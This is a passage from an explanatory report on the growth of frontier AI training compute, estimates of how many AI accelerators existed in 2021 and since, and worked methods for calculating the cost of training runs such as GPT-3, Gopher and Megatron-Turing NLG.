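The precise cut-off makes little difference, but this is weak evidence that large-scale models follow a separate trend. Any such rule will separate the models that used the most compute in each period from the rest, even if all models follow one trend. The three tests also share most of their models. Sevilla and colleagues say that the slower growth might be noise, and the ranges for ordinary and large-scale models overlap.

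The two growth rates also could not both continue indefinitely. In early 2022, the trend line for large-scale models was about 30 times higher than the line for ordinary ones, but training compute was doubling every 9.9 months for large-scale models and every 5.7 months for ordinary ones. At those rates, the ordinary models would overtake the large-scale ones in about five and a half years.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends to a single slowing one because companies had sharply raised spending on a few projects around 2016, and because two trends fitted the years after 2017 better. They suggested that possible reasons for slower growth among the largest models included the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and undisclosed models. Gopher, for example, was undisclosed for most of 2021.

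By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Under this definition, the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.0 months. The old definition gives a factor of 3.7 a year on the same data, or a doubling every 6.4 months. The new rate hardly changes if the group is the top five or the top twenty.

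Epoch AI found a slowdown in 2018. After that, the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, doubling every 5.8 months. With the two AlphaGo programs included, it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every 7.0 months. Both doubling times are shorter than the 7.7 to 17.1 months that Sevilla and colleagues had given for large-scale models. The estimates cover different periods, but the gap shows how much a change in the definition or the data can affect the result, even when the published range looks wide.

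Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. CSET also wrote in 2023 that growth for the largest models "appears to be slowing". That growth was slower than before 2018, but still much faster than a doubling every 9.9 months.

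### Working out the record-holders by hand

Readers can check these rates using a few models that held the record for training compute. The estimates below come from two Epoch AI tables, one of training costs and one of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The number of doublings from one model to the next is log2 of the factor by which compute grew, and dividing the months between them by that number gives the doubling time.

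| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 8.6×10^23 | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.9 times | 3.8 months |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 8.4 times | 3.7 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4 times | 7.0 months |
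| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 9.2 times | 4.5 months |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 1.1 times | over 3 years |

At the end of 2021, this method gave a doubling time of 11 months, which seemed to support the slow trend for large-scale models. Including PaLM, from April 2022, shortened the doubling time since GPT-3 to 7.4 months. From Megatron-Turing to Grok 4, compute rose about 580 times in 45 months, doubling every 4.9 months. Over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, it doubled every 5.8 months, which matches Epoch AI's rate for frontier models after 2018.

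A single bad entry can greatly change a growth rate calculated over a short period. Epoch AI's figure for FLAN, which is probably too high, would make it the model with the most training compute as of September 2021. Record training compute would then have doubled every 5.7 months after GPT-3, and 2021 would no longer look like a slow year.

Errors in compute estimates affect the growth rate less when it is measured over a longer period, such as five years. Many developers stopped publishing the details of their training runs, so Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure for Grok 4 were off by that much in either direction, the doubling time since GPT-3 would be between 5.2 and 6.5 months.

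### The rate and the largest run in 2026

The estimate converted above is Epoch AI's newest, updated on 5 November 2026. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months. The estimate follows the five largest language models at any time, which gives a slightly shorter doubling time than the 5.8 months calculated from GPT-3 to Grok 4. This is probably because GPT-3 used far more compute than most other language models of 2020, so growth measured from it starts at a high point.

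In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but less certain estimates suggest that other runs have used more compute. Parekh reports in *AI Loops 101* (2026) that the *New York Times* put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or almost 10^27. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, used about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Nesov's figure covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

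The estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 are well below the trend line, at only 2 to 2.6 times Grok 4's figure. If the record had kept doubling every 5.2 months after Grok 4, it would have risen more than sevenfold by October 2026, to nearly 4×10^27 FLOP. Larger runs may be undisclosed, or growth may have paused again, as it did between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in pretraining growth and attributes it partly to developers finding other ways to improve their models. They put more effort into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and spent a lot of compute on experiments to find more efficient training methods.

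A longer slowdown is possible because part of the past growth came from extending training runs. According to Epoch AI, since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends the largest will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers could keep compute growing at the same rate only by adding chips faster or getting more computation from each one.

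## How to count the AI chips that existed in 2021

Chip makers rarely disclose how many AI accelerators they sell, so researchers estimate the number from revenue, shipments of all graphics chips, or the large clusters they know about. For Nvidia, which sold most of the accelerators in use in 2021, these estimates range from about 600,000 to 28 million chips a year.

### Chip generations and their speeds

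In 2021, Nvidia's customers were moving from the V100 to the faster A100, and Google was moving from the TPU v3 to the TPU v4, which it announced in May.

| Chip | Maker | Introduced | Peak speed at 16 bits (teraFLOP/s) | A model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nvidia | 2017 | 125 | GPT-3 |
| TPU v3 | Google | 2018 | 123 | Gopher |
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 312 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
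| TPU v4 | Google | 2021 | 275 | PaLM |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 989 | Grok-3 |

The A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100 at 16 bits, but by Lohn and Musser's figures it is only 20 to 40% faster at 32 bits. Adding up the speeds of different chips therefore requires using the same number format for all of them.

The older chips stayed in use. Epoch AI estimates that Volta, the V100's generation, still supplied 74% of the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2020. Ampere, the A100's generation, overtook it in the third quarter of 2021 and reached 66% by the end of the year. Even then, there were probably more V100s than A100s, because each A100 has two and a half times the computing power of a V100.

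TPUs are harder to count because Google used them for its own work and rented them out by the hour rather than selling them, so there are no sales figures. Lohn and Musser cite a report that Nvidia had 80% of the market for data-centre accelerators, but that figure may leave out chips that companies make for themselves. Epoch AI notes that TPUs may provide as much total computing power as Nvidia's chips. If that was already true in 2021, Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power was closer to half.

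### Who was short of chips

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 had several causes. During the pandemic, people bought computers and games consoles to use at home, and companies bought equipment for remote work. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022), which reports results for the year to January 2022, lists hybrid working as one reason its workstation graphics revenue doubled. Supply could not keep up because most chip designers, including Nvidia, pay other companies' factories (foundries) to make their chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Cryptocurrency prices also rose, so people could make money by running gaming cards day and night to earn new coins (mining).

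Lohn and Musser report that GPUs were selling for two or three times their retail price, while the shortage of other chips stalled car production and delayed iPhones and consoles. Nvidia limited the mining speed of nearly all its newest desktop gaming cards and sold separate processors to miners, which brought in $550 million, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Total mining demand was certainly higher, but Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into how many of its other GPUs went to miners.

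Data-centre chips were probably less scarce than gaming cards. TSMC in Taiwan made the A100, whereas Samsung made the gaming cards of the same generation, so the two did not compete for the same production lines. Miners also had little reason to pay $10,000 or more for an A100. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $1.90 billion in the quarter ending in January 2021 to $3.26 billion a year later. Lohn and Musser found that the price of renting a GPU had stayed constant at Amazon since at least 2017 and at Google since at least 2019, which would be unlikely if data-centre chips had been as scarce as gaming cards.

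Rising sales and steady prices don't rule out unmet demand, because some customers may have been waiting for delivery. Nvidia's outstanding orders with suppliers and long-term supply commitments grew from $2.54 billion to $9.00 billion over the year, which it attributed to "longer lead-times throughout the supply chain". For comparison, everything it sold that year cost $9.44 billion to produce. Nvidia's filing does not divide the commitments between gaming and data-centre chips.

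Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips grew 2.5-fold in 2020, 2.4-fold in 2021 and 2.6-fold in 2022. These estimates show no clear sign that the shortage held back AI chips in 2021, though sales might have grown even faster without it.

### Counting from revenue

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $10.61 billion in its 2022 fiscal year, up 58% from $6.70 billion the year before. That fiscal year ended on 30 January 2022, so it covers almost exactly the calendar year 2021. Mistaking the figure for calendar 2022 revenue would give an estimate about 30% too low, because revenue in the following fiscal year was $15.0 billion.

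To turn revenue into chips, an estimator has to remove the revenue from other products and divide the rest by the average price. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of data-centre revenue came from accelerators and the rest from networking equipment. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. Applied to fiscal 2022, this gives:

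1. Revenue from accelerators: $10.61 billion × 0.8 ≈ $8.5 billion
2. At $15,000 each: about 570,000 A100s
3. At $10,000 each: about 850,000 A100s

The price is the least certain part of this calculation. In 2020, Nvidia listed a server with eight A100s at $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip, but that price included the rest of the server and excluded bulk discounts. Other companies assembled most of the servers, using chips bought separately from Nvidia. If the average price in 2021 was above $15,000, fewer than 570,000 A100s would account for all the revenue.

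Epoch AI's published chip counts start slightly too late for 2021, but their first entry is a useful check. For the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI estimates 147,645 A100s, with a 90% range of about 113,000 to 191,000. The entry is marked as incomplete because the data begin with Nvidia's fiscal quarter on 31 January, so it covers only 60 of the quarter's 90 days. Scaling it up gives:

147,645 × 90 ÷ 60 ≈ 221,000 A100s

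Nvidia's revenue for the previous quarter supports this figure. Dividing 80% of that $3.26 billion by $12,250, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, gives about 213,000 chips. Multiplying the incomplete figure by four would give a yearly rate of about 590,000 A100s instead of nearly 890,000.

This check confirms the reading of the incomplete entry, but it is not fully independent. Both numbers depend on Nvidia's revenue and the same assumed prices, so an error in those prices would affect both.

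### Counting from shipments

In their report for CSET, Lohn and Musser began with the number of GPUs of every kind that manufacturers shipped. They reached 35 million data-centre accelerators a year in these steps:

1. All GPUs shipped in the second quarter of 2021: 123 million
2. Nvidia's share, 15.23%: about 18.7 million
3. Over a full year: about 75 million
4. Share going to data centres, 37%: about 28 million
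5. Other makers' chips added, with Nvidia at 80% of the market: about 35 million

The first steps are sound. Nvidia's share is low because the 123 million includes the graphics units built into ordinary PC processors, most of which come from Intel. But in step 4, Lohn and Musser applied 37%, the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue, to the number of units. That would be right only if a data-centre chip sold for the same price as a gaming chip.

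The count of 28 million chips is hard to reconcile with revenue of $10.61 billion, because it implies an average price of about $380 when an A100 cost at least $10,000. Lohn and Musser acknowledge in a footnote that high-end AI processors cost more than most consumer GPUs and that fewer probably reached data centres than they had calculated. They also note that the total includes chips better suited to running models than to training them.

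They then assumed every accelerator could run at 163 teraFLOP/s, the speed Narayanan and colleagues had measured on A100s. At that speed, a single year's 35 million chips would perform 5.7×10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that even at the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips had a combined peak speed of only 3.9×10^21 FLOP/s.

Lohn and Musser wrote that the figure did not need to be precise, which was largely true for their purpose. They were estimating when the most demanding AI model would need every available chip if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. Even a 40-fold error, roughly the gap between 28 million chips and 700,000 A100s, moves that date by only about 18 months. The error matters far more when estimating what share of the supply one project would need. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year,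 or 0.2% of the annual supply. If the supply were 700,000 A100s, the share would be 12%.

### Flagship chips and cheaper ones

Figures from the analysis firm TechInsights imply that Nvidia shipped about 2.6 million data-centre GPUs in 2022. That is less than a tenth of the 28 million that Lohn and Musser estimated for 2021, when sales were lower, and roughly three times the number of A100s that the revenue method would give for 2022.

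The second gap is probably real, because "data-centre GPU" covers more than the A100. Nvidia also sold smaller, cheaper cards, mainly for running trained models. Its revenue from data-centre computing products in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. That is about $4,300 for each of the 2.6 million chips, well below the price of an A100. For example, if A100s sold for $12,000 and all the other cards for $2,000, Nvidia would have had to sell about 600,000 A100s and 2 million cheaper cards to match both the revenue and the number of chips.

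Epoch AI's sales model leaves out these lesser cards and assigns their revenue to the flagship chips, so it probably counts too many A100s and too few chips overall. The number of flagship chips matters more than the total for estimating how many large training runs the world could support. A reasonable upper estimate for 2021 is in the high hundreds of thousands of flagship chips a year.

### Adding up the installed chips

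Yearly sales leave out the chips that customers already had. For the total, Epoch AI combined Nvidia's revenue with a database of AI clusters whose chips and starting dates are known:

1. For each quarter, it counted the chips of each type that went into the known clusters and multiplied them by their estimated prices.
2. It compared that spending with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, allowing three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. The known clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the total.
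3. It scaled up the number of chips to match the revenue, on the assumption that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips.
4. It multiplied each number by the chip's peak speed at 16 bits and removed chips as they wore out, after five years on average.

By the end of 2021, the total was about 3.3×10^20 FLOP/s, with 2.2×10^20 from Ampere chips and 1.1×10^20 from Volta chips. Dividing these figures by the speeds of the A100 and the V100 gives the equivalent of about 700,000 A100s and 880,000 V100s. The Ampere figure rose by 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s during the year, equivalent to about 600,000 A100s, which is close to the lower result from the revenue method.

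The quarterly figures are less reliable than the yearly ones because they depend on which clusters opened in each quarter. Ampere's total does not change between the second and third quarters of 2020, then rises tenfold in the fourth. The assumption about missing clusters also biases the estimates towards flagship chips, since the database concentrates on very large installations. Epoch AI tested several of its other assumptions. When it varied the yearly fall in chip prices between 10% and 40%, for example, its total for the end of 2024 ranged from 3×10^21 to 5×10^21 FLOP/s.

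### How little of the total one run used

The largest training runs of 2021 used a tiny part of this capacity. The table compares some of the biggest machines and runs with the 3.3×10^20 FLOP/s of Nvidia chips installed at the end of the year. That total excludes TPUs, so their percentages show only relative size.

| Machine or run | Chips | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Compared with Nvidia's installed total |
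|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, a US government supercomputer | 27,648 V100s | 3,460 | 1.0% |
| Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer | 4,480 A100s | 1,400 | 0.4% |
| Microsoft's cluster for OpenAI | about 10,000 V100s | 1,250 | 0.4% |
| One TPU v4 pod | 4,096 TPU v4s | 1,130 | 0.3% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG run | probably 3,360 A100s | 1,050 | 0.3% |
| Gopher run | 4,096 TPU v3s | 500 | 0.2% |

If all of Nvidia's installed chips could have worked together at 30% utilisation, they would have done the 8.6×10^23 FLOP needed to train Megatron-Turing in about 2.4 hours. But they belonged to thousands of owners, most were busy with other work, and no network connected them all. The maximum size of a frontier training run therefore depended on how many chips one organisation could obtain and connect in one place, rather than on how many existed worldwide.

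The largest run's share of installed computing power had fallen since GPT-3. In mid-2020, Nvidia's installed chips had a combined capacity of about 8.4×10^19 FLOP/s. If OpenAI did use 10,000 V100s, GPT-3 took up 1.5% of that, about five times Megatron-Turing's share at the end of 2021. Installed capacity quadrupled in those eighteen months, while the compute used for the largest published run grew less than threefold. The slow growth of record runs in 2021 was therefore probably not caused by too few chips worldwide, although individual developers may still have had to wait for theirs.

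### Growth since 2021

The installed computing power of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling roughly every ten months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 2.5 for the yearly growth. The table shows the total of Epoch AI's estimates for all chip generations at the end of each year.

| End of year | Installed Nvidia computing power (FLOP/s) | Growth over the year | Generation with the largest share |
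|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.4×10^19 | | Volta (V100) |
| 2020 | 1.4×10^20 | 2.5 times | Volta (V100) |
| 2021 | 3.3×10^20 | 2.4 times | Ampere (A100) |
| 2022 | 8.5×10^20 | 2.6 times | Ampere (A100) |
| 2023 | 1.4×10^21 | 1.7 times | Ampere (A100) |
| 2024 | 3.9×10^21 | 2.7 times | Hopper (H100) |

Frontier training compute grew much faster, four- to fivefold a year, partly because training runs became longer. Without the longer runs, more chips per run and faster chips would have increased it about 2.4-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the installed total.

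For recent years, Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines as the number of H100s with the same total peak speed at 8 bits. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The unit does not account for differences in memory or networking, so two stocks of chips with the same total may perform differently. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2021 come to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, based on their 16-bit speeds.

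By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which is 60 times Nvidia's total four years earlier. If TPUs had provided as much total computing power as Nvidia's chips in 2021, the world total would have grown about 30-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

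The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that it is rising 2.5-fold a year, after rising about sixfold in 2023. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, the chip designer that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs had six times the computing power of all the Nvidia data-centre chips installed at the end of 2021.

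Capacity is also more concentrated. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than four times Nvidia's 2021 total. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025 for training, research and serving users. The leading developers can still expand faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it, but this has a limit. In Epoch AI's example, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples, they would hold about 80% of the total within five years.

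### The memory shortage

In 2021, Nvidia earned more from gaming ($12.46 billion) than from data centres ($10.61 billion). Since 2024, data centres have provided over 80% of its revenue. Demand for AI chips now affects other industries because each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make in quantity. The same companies supply the memory in phones, cars and consoles.

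Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. It also reports that demand for AI chips raised prices for phones, cars and consoles that year.

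Epoch AI also quotes an executive vice president of Micron, who in December 2025 called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry. Computing power was still scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year by May. It had held steady through the shortage of 2021. Projecting the number of accelerators from factory capacity alone would now miss the limit on memory supply, because a processor cannot ship as an AI chip until its memory arrives.

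## How to work out what a training run cost

Published costs for a single training run can differ by a factor of a hundred, mostly because they measure different things. Training GPT-3 used up about $2 million of hardware and electricity, but buying the chips would have cost more than $200 million.

| Measure | Question it answers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cost | What would an outsider pay to repeat the run on rented chips? | about $5 million |
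| Amortised cost | How much hardware value and electricity did the run use up? | $2 million |
| Purchase price | How much would it cost to buy the whole cluster before starting? | about $240 million |
| Development cost | What did the model cost with staff and trial runs included? | $6 million to $9 million |

The amortised figure comes from Epoch AI, and the calculations below give the others. Microsoft provided the cluster, so OpenAI did not have to raise $240 million.

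### Amortised cost

The most detailed public cost model is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware and applied them to 41 frontier models. They estimate what the hardware was worth when training began, then charge the run for the value the hardware lost during training.

The model assumes that hardware loses value at the rate at which new chips improve. The computation a dollar buys grows by 0.14 factors of ten a year, so a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. The cost of the hardware is then:

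amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years. The 0.322 is 0.14 × ln(10), the fraction of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate.

Google's TPUs have no market price, so Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for the TPU v3, which trained Gopher. Manufacturing one cost about $2,591, and a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $10,742. They used the geometric mean, $5,276. The calculation for Gopher is:

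1. One chip: $5,276
2. With its share of the server (× 1.64): $8,650
3. With the network between servers (× 1.23): $10,640
4. After two and a half years of depreciation, from the chip's announcement in May 2018 to November 2020 (÷ 2.24): $4,750
5. Use: 4,096 chips × 920 hours ≈ 3.77 million chip-hours, or 430 chip-years
6. Value lost: $4,750 × 430 × 0.322 ≈ $660,000
7. Electricity: 1,152 MWh at $70 each ≈ $80,000

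The total is about $740,000. Epoch AI's figure is $600,000, probably because it assumes a later start date. Cottier and colleagues usually estimate when training began by counting back from publication, but DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it. If the run had started in September 2021, the chips would have been ten months older and the total would be about $590,000.

Cottier and colleagues expect their amortised costs to be right within a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs. Epoch AI's figures for five language models of 2021, in 2023 dollars, should be read with that in mind:

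| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost | Cost per 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6×10^23 | $4 million | $470,000 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7×10^23 | $800,000 | $220,000 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 6.3×10^23 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| GLaM | Google | 3.6×10^23 | $500,000 | $140,000 |
| HyperCLOVA | NAVER | 2.0×10^23 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

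Gopher and GLaM look cheap largely because TPUs cost about half as much as equivalent GPUs in the cost model. Gopher's compute figure also includes recomputation, which lowers its cost per operation by about a fifth.

Dividing cost by compute is a quick way to find bad entries. Epoch AI lists FLAN at $200,000 for 2.0×10^24 FLOP, or $10,000 per 10^23 FLOP. LaMDA, which is the same size, also cost $200,000, but its ratio is $56,000 per 10^23. This is further evidence that FLAN's compute figure is too high. The image model ViT-G/14 has an even lower ratio, at $4,000 for 5.8×10^22 FLOP, or about $6,900 per 10^23, so its cost is probably wrong too.

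Only two developers have published enough for outsiders to check estimates of their training costs. Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour according to its logbook, or $1.98 million in total. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million in rent and $700,000 in amortised cost. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the final run's share of the project's grant suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $2 million in rent and $800,000 to $900,000 in amortised cost. Both amortised estimates were too low, though by less than a factor of three.

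### Gopher at cloud prices

The rental method needs only the chip-hours and an hourly price. At Google's prices, Lohn and Musser's 57 hours for one petaFLOP/s-day cost $450. That price is for a four-chip TPU v3 board, the unit that Google rented out. Tom's Hardware's *Google Deploys TPU To Google Cloud Service* describes the same arrangement for the previous generation. The cost of Gopher is then:

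1. Price per board: $450 ÷ 57 hours ≈ $7.89 an hour
2. Price per chip: $7.89 ÷ 4 ≈ $1.97 an hour
3. Gopher: 3.77 million chip-hours × $1.97 ≈ $7.4 million

Applying the board's price to every chip would overstate the cost, at nearly $30 million. Multiplying Gopher's 7,300 petaFLOP/s-days by $450 would understate it, at $3.3 million, because the $450 rate applies only to chips running at their full advertised speed. Gopher's chips ran at well under half that speed.

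Nobody could simply have rented Gopher's chips for 38 days at this price. According to an archived copy of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could rent single boards by the hour but could not combine them on one job. To use connected boards, they needed either a trial allowance from Google or a commitment of one to three years, and the largest group had 2,048 cores, or 1,024 chips. Renting 4,096 chips for a year at $1.97 an hour each would cost about $71 million before any discount.

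### Why renting looks ten times as expensive

Gopher's rental cost of $7.4 million is ten times the $740,000 calculated above. Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were about twice as high on average, so this gap is unusually large. Three differences account for most of it.

The amortised cost uses Google's estimated cost of producing a TPU. Valuing each TPU instead at $10,742, the price a comparable GPU would have sold for, doubles the hardware cost from $660,000 to $1.3 million.

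The amortised cost also falls as chips age, while cloud prices hardly changed in this period. Treating Gopher's chips as new raises the hardware cost again, to $3.0 million, or $3.1 million with electricity.

Finally, $1.97 is the price without a long commitment. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour on demand and $1.116 with a three-year commitment, a 55% discount. The same discount on TPUs would reduce Gopher's rent to $3.3 million.

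The two methods then differ by only about $200,000. The match is partly luck, because the discount comes from a different chip and a cloud provider must also pay for buildings, staff and hours when nobody rents the hardware. But it shows that the tenfold gap can exist even if the chip-hours are correct.

The amortised figure is closer to what Google spent. The rental figure is arguably appropriate if Google could have rented those chips to customers instead, because training Gopher would then have cost it that income. Only the rental or purchase price is relevant to an outside laboratory.

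### Megatron-Turing NLG and the $100 million mistake

Lohn and Musser use cloud prices because, they argue, providers have fairly narrow margins and most major AI projects have rented their computing power. Prices for Nvidia's Selene supercomputer support the point about margins, but only for long rentals. *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, an article about language models on the machine, prices Selene's original 280 servers at about $85 million, including networking and storage, or perhaps $75 million after discounts. It also gives Amazon's prices for renting the same number of A100s.

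Those prices can be applied to Megatron-Turing NLG, assuming the 280-server set-up and 1,147 hours of training:

| Way of paying | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand | $9,176 | $10.5 million |
| Amazon, three-year commitment | $3,240 | $3.7 million |
| Buying for $75 million and spreading the price over three years | $2,852 | $3.3 million |

The last row excludes power, cooling and staff. Once those are added, a three-year rental cost little more than ownership. On-demand rental cost nearly three times as much. The developers probably used 420 servers. In that case, the run took less time but used about 11% more chip-hours, which raises the on-demand cost to $11.7 million.

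Cottier and colleagues' formula gives about $2.3 million for the 280-server version, compared with Epoch AI's $4 million. Counting all 4,480 of Selene's chips, a mistake other estimators made, could explain a gap of this size. The gap is also within the method's stated margin of error.

When Microsoft and Nvidia announced the model, Hugging Face's *Large Language Models* said that anyone replicating it would have to spend close to $100 million. That is a fair estimate for a company that had to buy its own cluster, but it is far too high as the cost of the run, because the buyer would still own hundreds of nearly new servers after seven weeks of training.

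### GPT-3: from $1.65 million to $12 million

Estimates of GPT-3's training cost vary even though most use rental prices. Lohn and Musser's $1.65 million is the cost of 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days at about $450 each. They assumed TPUs running at full speed to avoid exaggerating the cost of large models, and wrote that $4.6 million was probably more accurate. They consider 30 to 50% of peak speed achievable in practice, which would raise their estimate to between $3.3 million and $5.5 million.

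The $4.6 million estimate comes from Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Li assumed that each V100 would run at 28 teraFLOP/s:

1. 3.14×10^23 ÷ 28×10^12 ≈ 1.12×10^10 seconds, or 355 years on one chip
2. 355 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.6 million

Li called 28 teraFLOP/s the V100's theoretical speed at 16 bits. The true peak is 125 teraFLOP/s, but 28 is close to what a real run achieves. Patterson and colleagues, using measurements from OpenAI, report 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at 24.6 teraFLOP/s each. That is 3.55 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at Li's price. At Google's on-demand price of $2.48 per chip-hour, they would cost $8.8 million.

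Nvidia's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* cites still higher estimates of about $12 million. With the measured chip-hours, that total would require a price of $3.38 per V100-hour, more than twice what Li found. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the hourly price.

The same chip-hours give an amortised cost of $1.9 million, close to Epoch AI's $2 million. V100s cost $11,458 each in 2018. Including the rest of the servers and the network, the purchase price comes to about $23,800 per chip, or $238 million for 10,000 chips.

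### Staff and trial runs

These figures for individual runs all leave out failed attempts, smaller test models and later adjustments. For example, Rae and colleagues say that Gopher's reported compute is a lower bound that excludes development and interrupted work.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the whole development of a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a few cases:

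- The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone used at least 14% as much compute as the final run.
- OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- BLOOM's final run used only 37% of the project's energy.

At the median, Gopher's $740,000 rises to about $1.6 million, excluding staff costs. To estimate those, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed in each model's paper. They assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the project and cost $330,000 a year, including company shares. Both assumptions are rough, especially for OpenAI in 2020, when its shares were hard to value.

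By this method, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. If company shares given to staff are left out, the staff portion is 19 to 33%. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-3 came to about $4 million, which implies a total of $6 million to $9 million. That total excludes buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

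Chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of the final run alone, on average. The rest of the servers account for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%. Multiplying the number of chips by their retail price therefore leaves out roughly half of what the cluster cost.

### How much computation a dollar bought

The cost of a run also depends on price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Lohn and Musser wrote that the A100 offered only 5% more of it than the V100. Their comparison uses Google's hourly prices and each chip's speed at 32 bits, but large language models trained mostly with 16-bit numbers:

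| | V100 | A100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $2.48 | $2.939 | |
| Peak speed at 32 bits (teraFLOP/s) | 14 to 16.4 | 19.5 | 0 to 18% |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 111% |

Their 5% is within the range for 32 bits. At 16 bits, a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation on an A100 as on a V100. Purchase prices give a similar ratio. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018 and an A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, so the A100 delivered 1.9 times the speed per dollar.

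The difference was even larger in real training runs. The V100s that trained GPT-3 averaged 24.6 teraFLOP/s each, while the A100s that trained Megatron-Turing averaged about 94, not counting recomputation. At Google's prices, the A100s did 3.2 times as much useful computation per dollar, although part of the gain came from better software and networks.

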